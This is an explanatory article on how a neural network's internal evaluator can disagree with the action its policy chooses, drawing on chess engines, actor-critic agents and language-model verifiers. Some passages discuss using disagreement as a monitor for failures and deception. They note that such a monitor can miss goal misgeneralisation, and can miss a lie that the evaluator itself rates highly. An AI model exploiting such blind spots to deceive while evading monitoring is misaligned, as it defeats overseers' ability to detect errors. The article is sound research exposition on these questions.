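# When a neural network's own evaluation disagrees with the action it chooses

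## What are the internal evaluator and the policy?

Many AI systems have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how good a situation is. The two parts are usually trained in the same run and often share most of one neural network, but they can contradict each other. For example, a chess program might estimate a 40% chance of winning after move A and a 90% chance after move B, but still play A.

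The example doesn't show which part is mistaken. A may be a blunder that the rating correctly marks as bad, or A may force a win and the rating may be wrong. The part that chooses moves is the policy. The part that rates positions is an internal evaluator, which means any component of a system, use of it, or reading decoded from it that rates the system's states, actions or answers. When the chosen action doesn't have the highest rating, the system shows evaluator-action disagreement. The action regret is the highest rating minus the chosen action's rating, which is 50 percentage points here.

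### Policy, reward and value

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Designers set the reward by hand or write a program that computes it. In chess, for example, a win might earn 1 and a loss −1. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

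A value function estimates future reward. V(s) estimates the total reward that the system will collect from state s onwards, and it is trained towards the total that the system actually went on to collect. Q(s,a) estimates the same total when the system first takes action a in state s, and it is trained towards the reward that followed that action. A researcher looking for disagreement can use Q to rank the actions in a state directly. V gives one number for the whole state, so to rank moves with it, the researcher has to apply it to the position that each move leads to. The rules of chess determine those positions, but in a messier environment the researcher needs a simulator.

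An actor-critic agent trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a value function, called the critic. The critic learns by comparing its predictions with the actual rewards. The actor learns from the difference between the result and the critic's prediction, so an action that turns out better than predicted becomes more likely. After training, the actor picks actions from its own probabilities without using the critic, so a low rating from the critic cannot stop an action.

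Language models have a comparable pair. The generator is the model producing an answer, and the verifier (some papers write "validator") is the same model judging whether an answer is right. The generator learns from large amounts of text and then from examples of good responses. The verifier often gets no training of its own and relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of the two disagreeing. ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" to the statement that 7+8=15.

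### Tree search

Game engines combine the policy and value function through tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes the search in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Each simulation starts at the current position and at every step takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average rating of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus equal to c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a)), where P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it so far, ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets the size of the bonus. It favours moves with a high probability under the policy and few visits. When the simulation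 reaches a position new to the tree, the network rates it, and the search includes that rating in the average for every move that led there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts.

The same process supplies the training targets. AlphaZero's network has a shared body and two output heads. The policy head learns to reproduce the visit counts, and the value head learns to predict the final result of the game. The training objective adds up an error for each head and a penalty on large weights. No term rewards agreement between the heads, and Grupen and colleagues regard this as the direct cause of the contradictions they found. Search can hide such contradictions, because an engine whose policy head gives the winning move too low a probability may still find that move after enough simulations. In a game engine, "the policy" can therefore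 mean either the raw output of the policy head or the move the engine plays after searching.

### Where to look for an evaluator

Researchers get a network's evaluations from four sources: a separate output head, the same model given a second prompt, a probe on the network's activations, and a value function inferred from its behaviour. These sources differ in how much of the evaluation comes from the network rather than the researcher.

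The most direct way to read a network's evaluation is from an output head. A chess network's value head and an agent's critic each output a number trained to be an evaluation, so the researcher only decides which states to feed in. Many language models have no such head. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic about as large as the language model, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and using their average reward as the point of comparison, so a model that has gone through GRPO alone has no value head to read.

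A researcher can instead ask a language model for its evaluation. The researcher uses a generator query to get an answer, then shows the same model that answer and asks whether it is right. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as a numerical score. The evaluation still comes from the model's ordinary output, but it can depend on how the researcher words the question.

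Both the verifier and the generator can be misleading in this method. A verifier that always replies "correct" carries no information, so Li and colleagues sometimes deliberately asked the generator for a wrong answer, and in other tasks made the verifier pick between two options in random order. A low probability from the generator is easy to misread as a judgment that the answer is wrong. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a good verifier should accept both, while a good generator will produce the everyday term far more often. The rarer term gets a low probability because people seldom write it.

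A probe takes more work to build. It is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Choi and colleagues trained theirs to predict the average reward of the model's other answers to the same prompt. Its inputs were the activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about each word. Across mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, this linear probe was competitive with a separate critic the size of the language model, and often more accurate. But it estimates the chance of success on the prompt, not the correctness of a particular answer, so it can identify a hard question without ranking two candidate answers to it.

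Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, study a quantity closer to the V(s) of a game engine. They treat the language model as a policy whose actions are the next pieces of text, and define V(s) as the probability that continuing from the text so far will end in a correct answer. Their probe still predicted success after they cut its input to fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Its predictions were only moderately accurate at the start of a response but improved by the end.

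A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it when it chooses. The probe also learned from labels of right and wrong that the researcher supplied. Xu and colleagues tested whether the network uses the information by silencing neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, they zeroed the top 1% of these "value neurons" in one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average over four layers, compared with 74.6% when they silenced the same number of random neurons. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, accuracy on that task hardly changed. These results are suggestive, but Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and silencing such neurons could do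 damage whatever they encode.

A value function that researchers infer from behaviour is the evaluator least directly connected to the network. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a record of choices that the reward would explain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the usual assumption, the softmax rule, under which an agent picks action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)), where the sum is over all available actions. Under that rule, the most probable action always has the highest Q. For the chess program that keeps playing A, the method therefore returns a value function that rates A above B, so it can't detect the disagreement, whatever the program's value head computed.

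Other assumptions would give other values. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is worse when the agent may be irrational. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Given a suitable planner, any reward fits any behaviour. An agent that pursues some reward well behaves exactly like one that pursues the opposite reward as badly as possible, and the two descriptions are about equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. Someone who sees only a program's moves therefore can't tell whether it is acting poorly on a good evaluation or faithfully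 following a bad one.

One partial way round this is to infer the values from one kind of choice and test them on another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and had language models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome a bell curve of utility, with the mean and spread that best reproduced the choices. When the largest models answered in free form, their choice matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The remaining cases count as disagreement, but the researchers built the evaluator from forced choices, and some of the mismatch may come from the fit or the change of question format.

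### Four combinations of right and wrong

We need an outside standard to judge whether an evaluator or an action is right, such as a solved game, an answer key, or the designers' intended goal. If exactly one action is best by that standard, the evaluator is right when it rates that action highest, and the system's chosen action is right when it is the best one.

| | Action right | Action wrong |
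|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator right** | Agreement, and nothing to flag | Disagreement: the case of interest |
| **Evaluator wrong** | Disagreement: a false alarm | Usually agreement: a shared error that raises no alarm |

The evaluator and the policy can disagree in two ways. Either the evaluation is right and the action is wrong, or the reverse, and a warning system is meant to detect only the first. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found examples of the first in the chess network Leela Chess Zero. On puzzles where the network drops a solution present in its middle layers, its value head rates the correct move above the chosen one 97.0% of the time.

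The evaluator can also be wrong when the policy is right. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position. It learned to play optimally, yet in some positions its policy head picked the winning move while its value head predicted a loss, sometimes with great confidence. The value errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. A wrong rating of the current position does not by itself mean a wrong ranking of the moves, because that ranking depends on the ratings of the positions they lead to. Still, overriding the policy whenever such a value head predicted a loss would risk turning wins into draws or losses.

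Errors that the policy and the evaluator share are harder to detect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an actor-critic agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. The critic rated the end of the level far above everywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its ratings, so a monitor checking those ratings for a sign of the missed coin would have found none.

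The table says "usually" because of another result from the same agent. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest rating to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals, so they disagreed even though both had failed. Following the critic would have left the agent standing at the wall instead of collecting the coin.

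How useful disagreement is as a warning sign depends on how real cases divide among these cells. For ordinary failures, it depends on how often the action is wrong when the evaluator rates another one higher, and how many errors occur without disagreement. Disagreement might also flag deception, in which a system gives a misleading output while some part of it carries the correct assessment. Whether it does depends largely on what the evaluator rates. An estimate of whether a statement is true could contradict a lie, but a value function that tracks the system's own goal might rate a successful lie highest and so agree with the action.

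## How is their disagreement measured?

A policy gives probabilities and a value function gives ratings, so a researcher can't directly subtract one from the other. Some measures compare only the actions the two outputs favour, while others convert one output into the form of the other. The same position can look badly inconsistent on one measure and fine on another.

A made-up position shows this. A player has three moves, and a program's network gives these numbers:

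| Move | Policy probability | Value of the resulting position for the mover |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value head usually rates a position for the player whose turn it is, which after any of these moves is the opponent, so the researcher has to flip the sign to get the last column. The program plays A, its most probable move, although it rates B much higher.

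### Action regret

For a state s, the formula for action regret is:

regret(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_chosen)

In a board game with no reward before the end, Q(s,a) is the value of the position that move a leads to. The regret of A is therefore 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8, or 40% of the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. A program that sampled its moves from the policy, instead of always playing the most probable one, would have an average regret of 0.62.

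A standard result in reinforcement learning explains why this subtraction is a sensible one. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives a version of it for a policy π that acts over a fixed number of steps:

J* − J(π) = Σₕ E_π[V*ₕ(xₕ) − Q*ₕ(xₕ, πₕ(xₕ))]

J* is the total reward expected under the best possible policy, J(π) is the total expected under π, and xₕ is the state that π reaches at step h. V* and Q* are the true values under optimal play. Each term in the sum is the expected reward lost through one action if every later action is optimal, and these losses add up exactly to the policy's shortfall, J* − J(π). For example, an agent that loses 0.1 with one action and 0.3 with a later one ends up 0.4 short.

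The identity holds only for the true values. If the network's own ratings are used instead, a regret of 0.8 may come from an error in the rating of B. Random errors also push regret upwards. Suppose a network gives noisy ratings to thirty equally good moves. The highest rating will almost certainly be an overestimate, so the chosen move will usually show a positive regret even though no better move exists.

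The size of the regret matters most when actions are continuous, such as the force applied at a robot's joint. The actor will almost never choose exactly the force that the critic rates highest, so asking whether it chose the top-rated action is nearly pointless. *POISE* (2026) calculates the loss from a small miss when an agent keeps its old action after the state has changed. Close to the critic's top-rated action, the loss is about ½ ΔaᵀBΔa, where Δa is the difference from that action and B measures how sharply the rating falls around it. With a single control, a miss of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 if B is 2, but a loss of 1 if B is 200. *POISE* notes that this quantity describes the critic's preferred action, not what the actor does or the reward from the environment.

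Regret also does not depend on the probability the policy gave to the chosen action. The regret of A is 0.8 whether that probability was 0.99 or 0.36.

### KL divergence

Grupen and colleagues use a measure that takes in the whole policy. They first turn the values into a second policy, π_v, with a softmax over the positions that each move leads to:

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s′ₐ)) / Σ_b exp(v(s′_b))

Here s′ₐ is the position after move a. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

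D_KL(π_p ‖ π_v) = Σₐ π_p(a|s) · ln(π_p(a|s) / π_v(a|s))

The result is zero when the policy π_p and the value-based policy π_v are identical. It grows as π_p puts more weight on moves that π_v gives little weight. In the example, the softmax turns the three values into probabilities of about 0.225, 0.500 and 0.275, and the KL divergence from the policy is about 0.51.

The measure can give a perfect choice a higher score than this poor one. For example, a position might have seven moves, one that wins (+1) and six that lose (−1). A policy that gives the winning move a probability of 1 agrees completely with the evaluator and has zero regret. But the softmax gives that move a probability of only 0.55, so the KL divergence is −ln 0.55, or about 0.59.

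The softmax separates good moves from bad ones only weakly. Values between −1 and +1 differ by at most 2, so the best move can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the worst. Several losing moves together can then take up much of the probability. The penalty for perfect agreement also grows with the number of legal moves, reaching 1.59 with one winning move and 29 losing ones.

KL divergence therefore depends both on whether the policy and the evaluator favour different moves and on whether one distribution is sharper than the other. Researchers can sharpen the value-based policy by dividing every value by a temperature below 1 before applying the softmax. Grupen and colleagues use no temperature, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The table below compares the two positions at temperatures of 1 and 0.1. It also includes a version of the three-move position with a nearly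 flat policy of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

| Position | Regret | KL, temperature 1 | KL, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves, policy 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 5.40 |
| Three moves, policy 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 3.60 |
| Seven moves, all probability on the winning move | 0 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the KL divergence is highest in the only one of the three cases where the network's evaluation and policy agree. It is also almost zero for the flat policy, although the program still plays A and the regret hasn't changed. At a temperature of 0.1, the case of agreement correctly has the lowest divergence. But lower temperatures can exaggerate small differences in value. At 0.01, a policy that always plays a move worth 0.4 when another is worth 0.5 has a divergence of 10, even though the regret is only 0.1. No temperature is right for every network, so the choice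 needs a justification.

The flaw complicates one of Grupen and colleagues' arguments. They trained a version of AlphaZero from random starting positions, which gave it very accurate values in tic-tac-toe, but its KL divergence was still high. They take this as evidence that a value function can be accurate and still be inconsistent with the policy. They may be right, but accurate values near +1 and −1, paired with a policy that puts nearly all its weight on winning moves, would also give a high KL divergence without any contradiction. An average over positions can't distinguish between these explanations.

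The policy side of the comparison has a temperature as well. Grupen and colleagues do not use the raw output of the policy head as π_p. They define it by the number of times N(s,a) that tree search visited each move:

π_p(a|s) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

If search visited the three moves 70, 20 and 10 times, τ = 1 gives the original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Setting τ = 0.5 changes them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 and roughly doubles the KL divergence to 1.07, even though the network, the search and the chosen move are the same.

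### The Bellman check

The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For a game with no reward before the end, Sandmann and colleagues write it as:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · V(s′ₐ)

The value of a position under a policy should equal the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by the probability of each move. To measure the disagreement, a researcher computes this average from the network's other outputs and subtracts it from V(s), the value head's output for the position.

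In the example, the right-hand side is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.0 = −0.02. A value head that outputs −0.02 at the original position passes the check exactly, even though the program is about to play a move it rates 0.8 below the best one. The check is still working correctly, because −0.02 is an accurate forecast for a player who picks A 70% of the time. As Sandmann and colleagues point out, the value reflects the whole policy, while solving a puzzle depends only on the top move. They found a close match even on puzzles that Leela Chess Zero gets wrong. The average win probability on these was 21.6% when read directly and 23.0% when computed from the moves. Those are averages over thousands of puzzles, so overestimates in some positions could cancel underestimates in others.

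A stricter version assumes that the value describes optimal play. V(s) should then equal the value after the best move, which is 0.6 in the example, so a reading of −0.02 is 0.62 too low. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran a related test on Leela with its search turned on. They compared the engine's evaluation of a position before and after its recommended move, because the best move shouldn't change the expected result. They allowed for small differences because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on. This test can miss the problem too. If the program recommends A, the evaluation changes by only 0.18, from −0.02 to −0.2, and the test doesn't include an evaluation of B.

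Passing a Bellman check doesn't show that the values are accurate either. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compared the Bellman error ε, the difference between the two sides of the equation, with the value error Δ, the distance from the true value. They work with Q and a discount factor γ, which makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. The two errors are related by:

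ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ · E[Δ(s′,a′)]

The Bellman error subtracts the value error at the next step, so errors in the same direction partly cancel. If γ is 0.99 and every rating is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. An average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. In a board game without discounting, if the three move values and V(s) are all 0.3 too high, the position still passes the check exactly. The action regret is still 0.8, so neither measure detects the error.

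Incomplete data make the problem worse. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if a dataset lacks some of the situations the policy would go on to reach, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data. In experiments in standard test environments, value functions trained directly to reduce the Bellman error had lower Bellman errors but higher value errors than those trained by another method.

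### Same input or one step ahead

All the calculations above for the three-move position use values from after each move. To get them, the researcher plays A, runs the network on the new position, and repeats this for B and C. The policy head uses only the original position. If there are thirty legal moves, the evaluation takes thirty extra runs of the network, each on the position after a different move. A disagreement may therefore show only that a position is easier to judge once the move has been played.

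In Leela Chess Zero, the value head favours the correct move in 97.0% of failed puzzles. This figure comes entirely from comparisons of this kind, and Sandmann and colleagues state that the two heads do not contradict each other on the same input. Both the policy and the value head miss the win at the puzzle position, where the value head gives it an average probability of 21.6%. That probability rises to 75.6% once the solution move is on the board.

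To compare a network's evaluation with its choice on the same input, we need an evaluator that rates individual actions without seeing their results. An actor-critic agent's critic can do this if it estimates Q(s,a), because it takes the same state as the actor and rates each action. A probe can also do this if it reads the ratings from the activations that produced the choice. V(s) alone isn't enough, because a single value for the state, such as −0.02, doesn't favour any move. In the tic-tac-toe positions where AlphaZero's policy head picks a winning move and its value head predicts a loss, both heads have the same input, but we need the solved game to know that the move wins and that the outputs therefore conflict.

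The two kinds of comparison support different conclusions. If the evaluator ranks the actions correctly from the same input, the system had that information available when it chose. If the evaluator ranks them correctly only after looking one step ahead, the system could have chosen better with more computation. That may be enough for a monitor that can run the network extra times, but it's weak evidence that the network "knew" the right move.

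Grupen and colleagues derive the policy from visit counts, which gives it extra computation. In training, their search ran 25 simulations per move in tic-tac-toe and 50 in Connect Four. They compared the resulting policy with values from one step ahead. The search also used the value head to decide which moves to visit, so the policy and the values were not independent. Their measure describes how much the full program, including its search, disagrees with its value head. The raw policy head might disagree with the value head more or less.

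### Yes/no scores for language models

The simplest score for a language model is the share of its own answers that it accepts as verifier. To stop a verifier from getting 100% by accepting everything, Li and colleagues randomise which verdict would be consistent. For each question x, they score:

c = 1 if v(x, g(x,r)) = r, and 0 otherwise

Here r is +1 when the generator is prompted for a correct answer and −1 when it is prompted for a wrong one. The generator's answer is g, and the verifier's verdict v is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The model's consistency is the average of c. In tasks where the verifier chooses between two options in random order, r indicates which option a consistent verifier should pick. A verifier that always gives the same reply scores about 50%, which is the baseline.

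The score doesn't show which side failed. Suppose the researcher asks for a wrong sum and the generator accidentally gives the right one. An accurate verifier will call it true, and the pair counts as inconsistent. If the generator is asked for a right answer but gives a wrong one, and the verifier accepts it, the pair counts as consistent. The score also treats a verifier that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure.

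The level to beat depends on the mix of right and wrong answers that the verifier has to judge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, build this into their score for verifying facts:

U′ = (1 − α) · P(accepts a correct answer) + α · P(rejects a wrong answer) − max(α, 1 − α)

α is the share of wrong answers, and the last term is the score that a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. If one answer in ten is wrong, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its corrected score is zero. The choice of wrong answers matters as well. As Davidson and colleagues note, it's much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London".

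They call the difference between this score and the generator's accuracy the generation-verification gap. This gap doesn't measure how often the generator and verifier disagree on individual questions. Suppose each is right on 80% of questions, but they are never wrong on the same one. The gap is zero, yet they contradict each other on 40% of the questions.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term differently. It takes K answers to each question and uses a verification method to select one. The gap is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K, minus the share for which the method selects a correct one. If those shares are 90% and 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A large gap here means that verification is failing to find good answers, while in Davidson and colleagues' usage it means that verification is better than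 generation. The verifiers can also be separate models, in which case the gap doesn't measure an internal evaluator.

### Correlation of log-odds

A yes/no score on the generator's own output covers only answers the model was likely to give. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) wanted to include less likely answers too. They found that the small model Gemma-2-2B agrees that a poodle is a mammal but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability as the end of "A poodle is a kind of". The reverse happens with olives, where "fruit" is the model's most likely continuation but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

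They give each candidate answer two scores and measure how closely the scores move together. Both are log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

l_V = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

l_G = ln(P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)))

The verifier's score is l_V and the generator's score is l_G. If the verifier gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 10%, l_V is 2.2. If the generator gives the answer a probability of 20%, l_G is −1.4. Consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two scores over all the candidate answers. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The generator's score uses only the answer's first token (a word or part of a word). The researchers found this token highly informative in most cases, but two answers that start with the same token get the same score.

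A high correlation doesn't mean that the generator and verifier agree about which answers are right. If the generator's scores for three answers are −3, −1 and +1 and the verifier's are +2, +4 and +6, the correlation is perfect, but the verifier accepts all three. The correlation also rises with accuracy, because when a model is mostly right, both the generator and verifier score correct answers high and wrong answers low. This produces a correlation even if their scores are unrelated within each group. *RankAlign* therefore also reports the correlation for correct and incorrect answers separately. For the untrained Gemma-2-2B on a task about categories, it was 0.76 over all answers, 0.55 for correct ones and 0.45 for incorrect ones.

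Word frequency distorts the correlation too, as with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". In their 2026 work, Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction from a model of an ideally rational speaker. Let p_V be the speaker's confidence that an answer is correct. The probability of giving that answer when asked for a correct one is p_G = p_V × f, where f is how often the speaker uses the answer when believing it correct. The probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect answer is p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × f′, where f′ is how often the speaker uses it when believing it wrong. Dividing the first equation by the second gives:

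p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · (f′ / f)

If f and f′ are about equal, they cancel, and ln p_G − ln p_G′ should match the verifier's log-odds. For example, suppose a speaker is 99% sure that each of helium and oganesson is a noble gas, but says "helium" 300 times as often. Then p_G might be 0.297 for helium and 0.00099 for oganesson, and p_G′ might be 0.003 for helium and 0.00001 for oganesson. The ratio p_G/p_G′ is 99 for both elements, so the difference in frequency cancels.

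Rodriguez and colleagues tested the correction on existing models before any further training, because real language models aren't rational speakers and nobody can observe f and f′ directly. They calculated correlations separately for each prompt and then averaged them, to avoid mixing easy and hard prompts. They also tried a version that needs less computation, which replaces p_G′ with the probability the model gives the answer without a prompt.

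| Task | No correction | Correction with p_G′ | Cheaper correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Writing code | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Some of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the measure, but it is harder to say how much, because that depends on the correction. Rodriguez and colleagues write that both versions of the correction raised the correlation on every task, but in their figures the one that needs less compute lowered it for code.

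### What a sound measurement reports

A report should state the scale of the values behind each figure, because rescaling them can change the figure. If the program in the three-move example gave its values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1, they would be 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The regret would halve to 0.4, which is easy to correct for. The KL divergence would fall from 0.51 to 0.39, and a reader couldn't convert one figure into the other without knowing the scale and the softmax temperature. For a policy based on search, the report should also give the number of simulations and the temperature applied to the visit counts.

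The report should also state what input the evaluation and the choice of action each received. For a game engine, it should specify whether each used the original position or the position after the move. For a language model, it should give the full wording of both prompts and say whether the model could reason before giving a verdict. A verifier that is given a finished answer and room to check it has an advantage over the generator.

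Finally, a study should report the outside standard it uses to judge correctness. Small games provide the cleanest standard. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses Connect Four, 7×7 Hex and a set of artificial games, where exact values and optimal moves are available, so it can judge a network's values and its decisions separately. Othello and 9×9 Go are too large for that, so the paper measures playing strength against a fixed program instead. Playing strength can show that a system is good overall, but not whether a particular move was a mistake.

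For factual questions, the standard can be a set of labelled answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and calculate:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Two correct and three incorrect answers form six correct-incorrect pairs, and a method that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them scores 0.83. The same formula applies to the generator's probabilities, the model's probability of replying "True", and a probe on its activations, so their scores can be compared directly. For each question, the researchers used 1,000 sampled answers plus the model's most likely one, and added the known correct answer if it was missing. Without that addition, the test would leave out correct answers that the model recognises but never produces. Another language model labelled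 the answers by comparing them with the reference answer, so some labels may be wrong.

When no such standard exists, consistency checks can still show that there is an error, but not where it is. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts a team's chance of winning a tournament at 50%. To be consistent, it must put the team's chance of getting through the group stage at 50% or more. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

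## Do game engines play moves their own evaluation rates lower?

With search turned off, game engines sometimes play moves that their own evaluation rates lower. The policy head of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the AlphaZero design, picks the wrong move in thousands of chess puzzles where its value head rates the position after the right move higher. With search turned on, the engine finds the right move in nearly all of them. The way these networks learn also allows the reverse conflict, and a policy head has picked a winning move in a position that the value head rated as lost.

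### The AlphaZero loss

For one position from a self-play game, Grupen and colleagues give the quantity that training reduces as:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · ln p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game, v is the value head's prediction of it, π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the policy head's probability for that move. The last term penalises large weights θ. Leela's version differs slightly because its value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

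The value v and the probabilities p never appear in the same term of the loss. Suppose a position is winning, search put all its visits on the winning move, and the policy head gives that move a probability of 0.9 while the value head outputs −0.9. The policy term is then 0.11 and the value term is 3.61. The value term would still be 3.61 if the policy head had given the winning move a low probability, so the loss has no added penalty for the contradiction between the two heads.

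Training still puts some indirect pressure on the heads to agree, because they share most of the network and the search that produces π uses the values. If both heads matched their targets in every position, they would rarely conflict. But training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions, and elsewhere the heads can generalise differently.

### Forgotten puzzles in Leela Chess Zero

Sandmann and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 95 million parameters. The policy head normally reads only the output of the last layer. To see which move an earlier layer favoured, they zeroed everything that later layers would add, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and passed the result to the policy head. This technique, a version of the "logit lens", needs no extra training. That matters because a readout trained to predict the network's final move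 would tend to erase the differences they were looking for.

The intermediate readouts play weak but sensible chess. When each layer played its top move in a tournament, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 1670 for layer 13 and 2268 for the full network, so the last layer improves play a great deal overall. In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer ranked the right move first and the final output didn't. The researchers call these "forgotten" puzzles.

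They collected them from about 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, using these filters:

- The solution is at least three moves long, counting both sides, and isn't an immediate checkmate.
- A weaker chess network gives the first move less than 5% probability, so the puzzle is hard, and gives the opponent's reply more than 70%, so the line is forcing.
- The correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.
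- Once the earlier correct moves are on the board, the full network gives each of the player's remaining moves more than 50%.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters, applied to puzzles whose first move the network gets right, gave 23,601 for comparison.

The last filter probably affects the headline result, because it keeps puzzles that the network can solve once it is given the first move, and a value head is likely to rate such positions well. The value head prefers the position after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but that rate may not hold for all of Leela's mistakes. The figure also compares only the correct move and the chosen one. When the correct move is rated higher, the chosen move can't be the highest rated, but a third move could be rated above both. Because the set contains only failures, the figure gives no false-alarm rate.

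The failures have a clear pattern. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. In one, Black can win material by sacrificing a rook. The sacrifice is the top move from layer 4 to layer 13 and peaks at 88.0%, but in the final output it drops to 12.1%. The network prefers a rook move that gives up nothing, with 40.4%. The value head's ratings, from Black's side, are:

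| Position | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puzzle itself | 4.5% | 23.1% | 72.4% |
| After the sacrifice | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| After the chosen move | 0.8% | 25.6% | 73.6% |

If we score each position as the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, the action regret is about 1.7 out of a possible 2.

### The value head misses the win too

The first row of that table is as important as the second. Before anyone moves, the value head expects Black to lose. Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole set:

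| Puzzles | Win, at the puzzle | Draw, at the puzzle | Loss, at the puzzle | Win, after the solution move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

On the forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win, so it doesn't conflict with the policy until one move later.

The value head also passes the Bellman check on average, with a direct reading of 21.6% against 23.0% computed from the moves. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the solution move, which the policy still gives an average probability of 16.9%. The agreement is worse for draws, which the value head overestimates by 6.2 percentage points compared with its ratings one move later.

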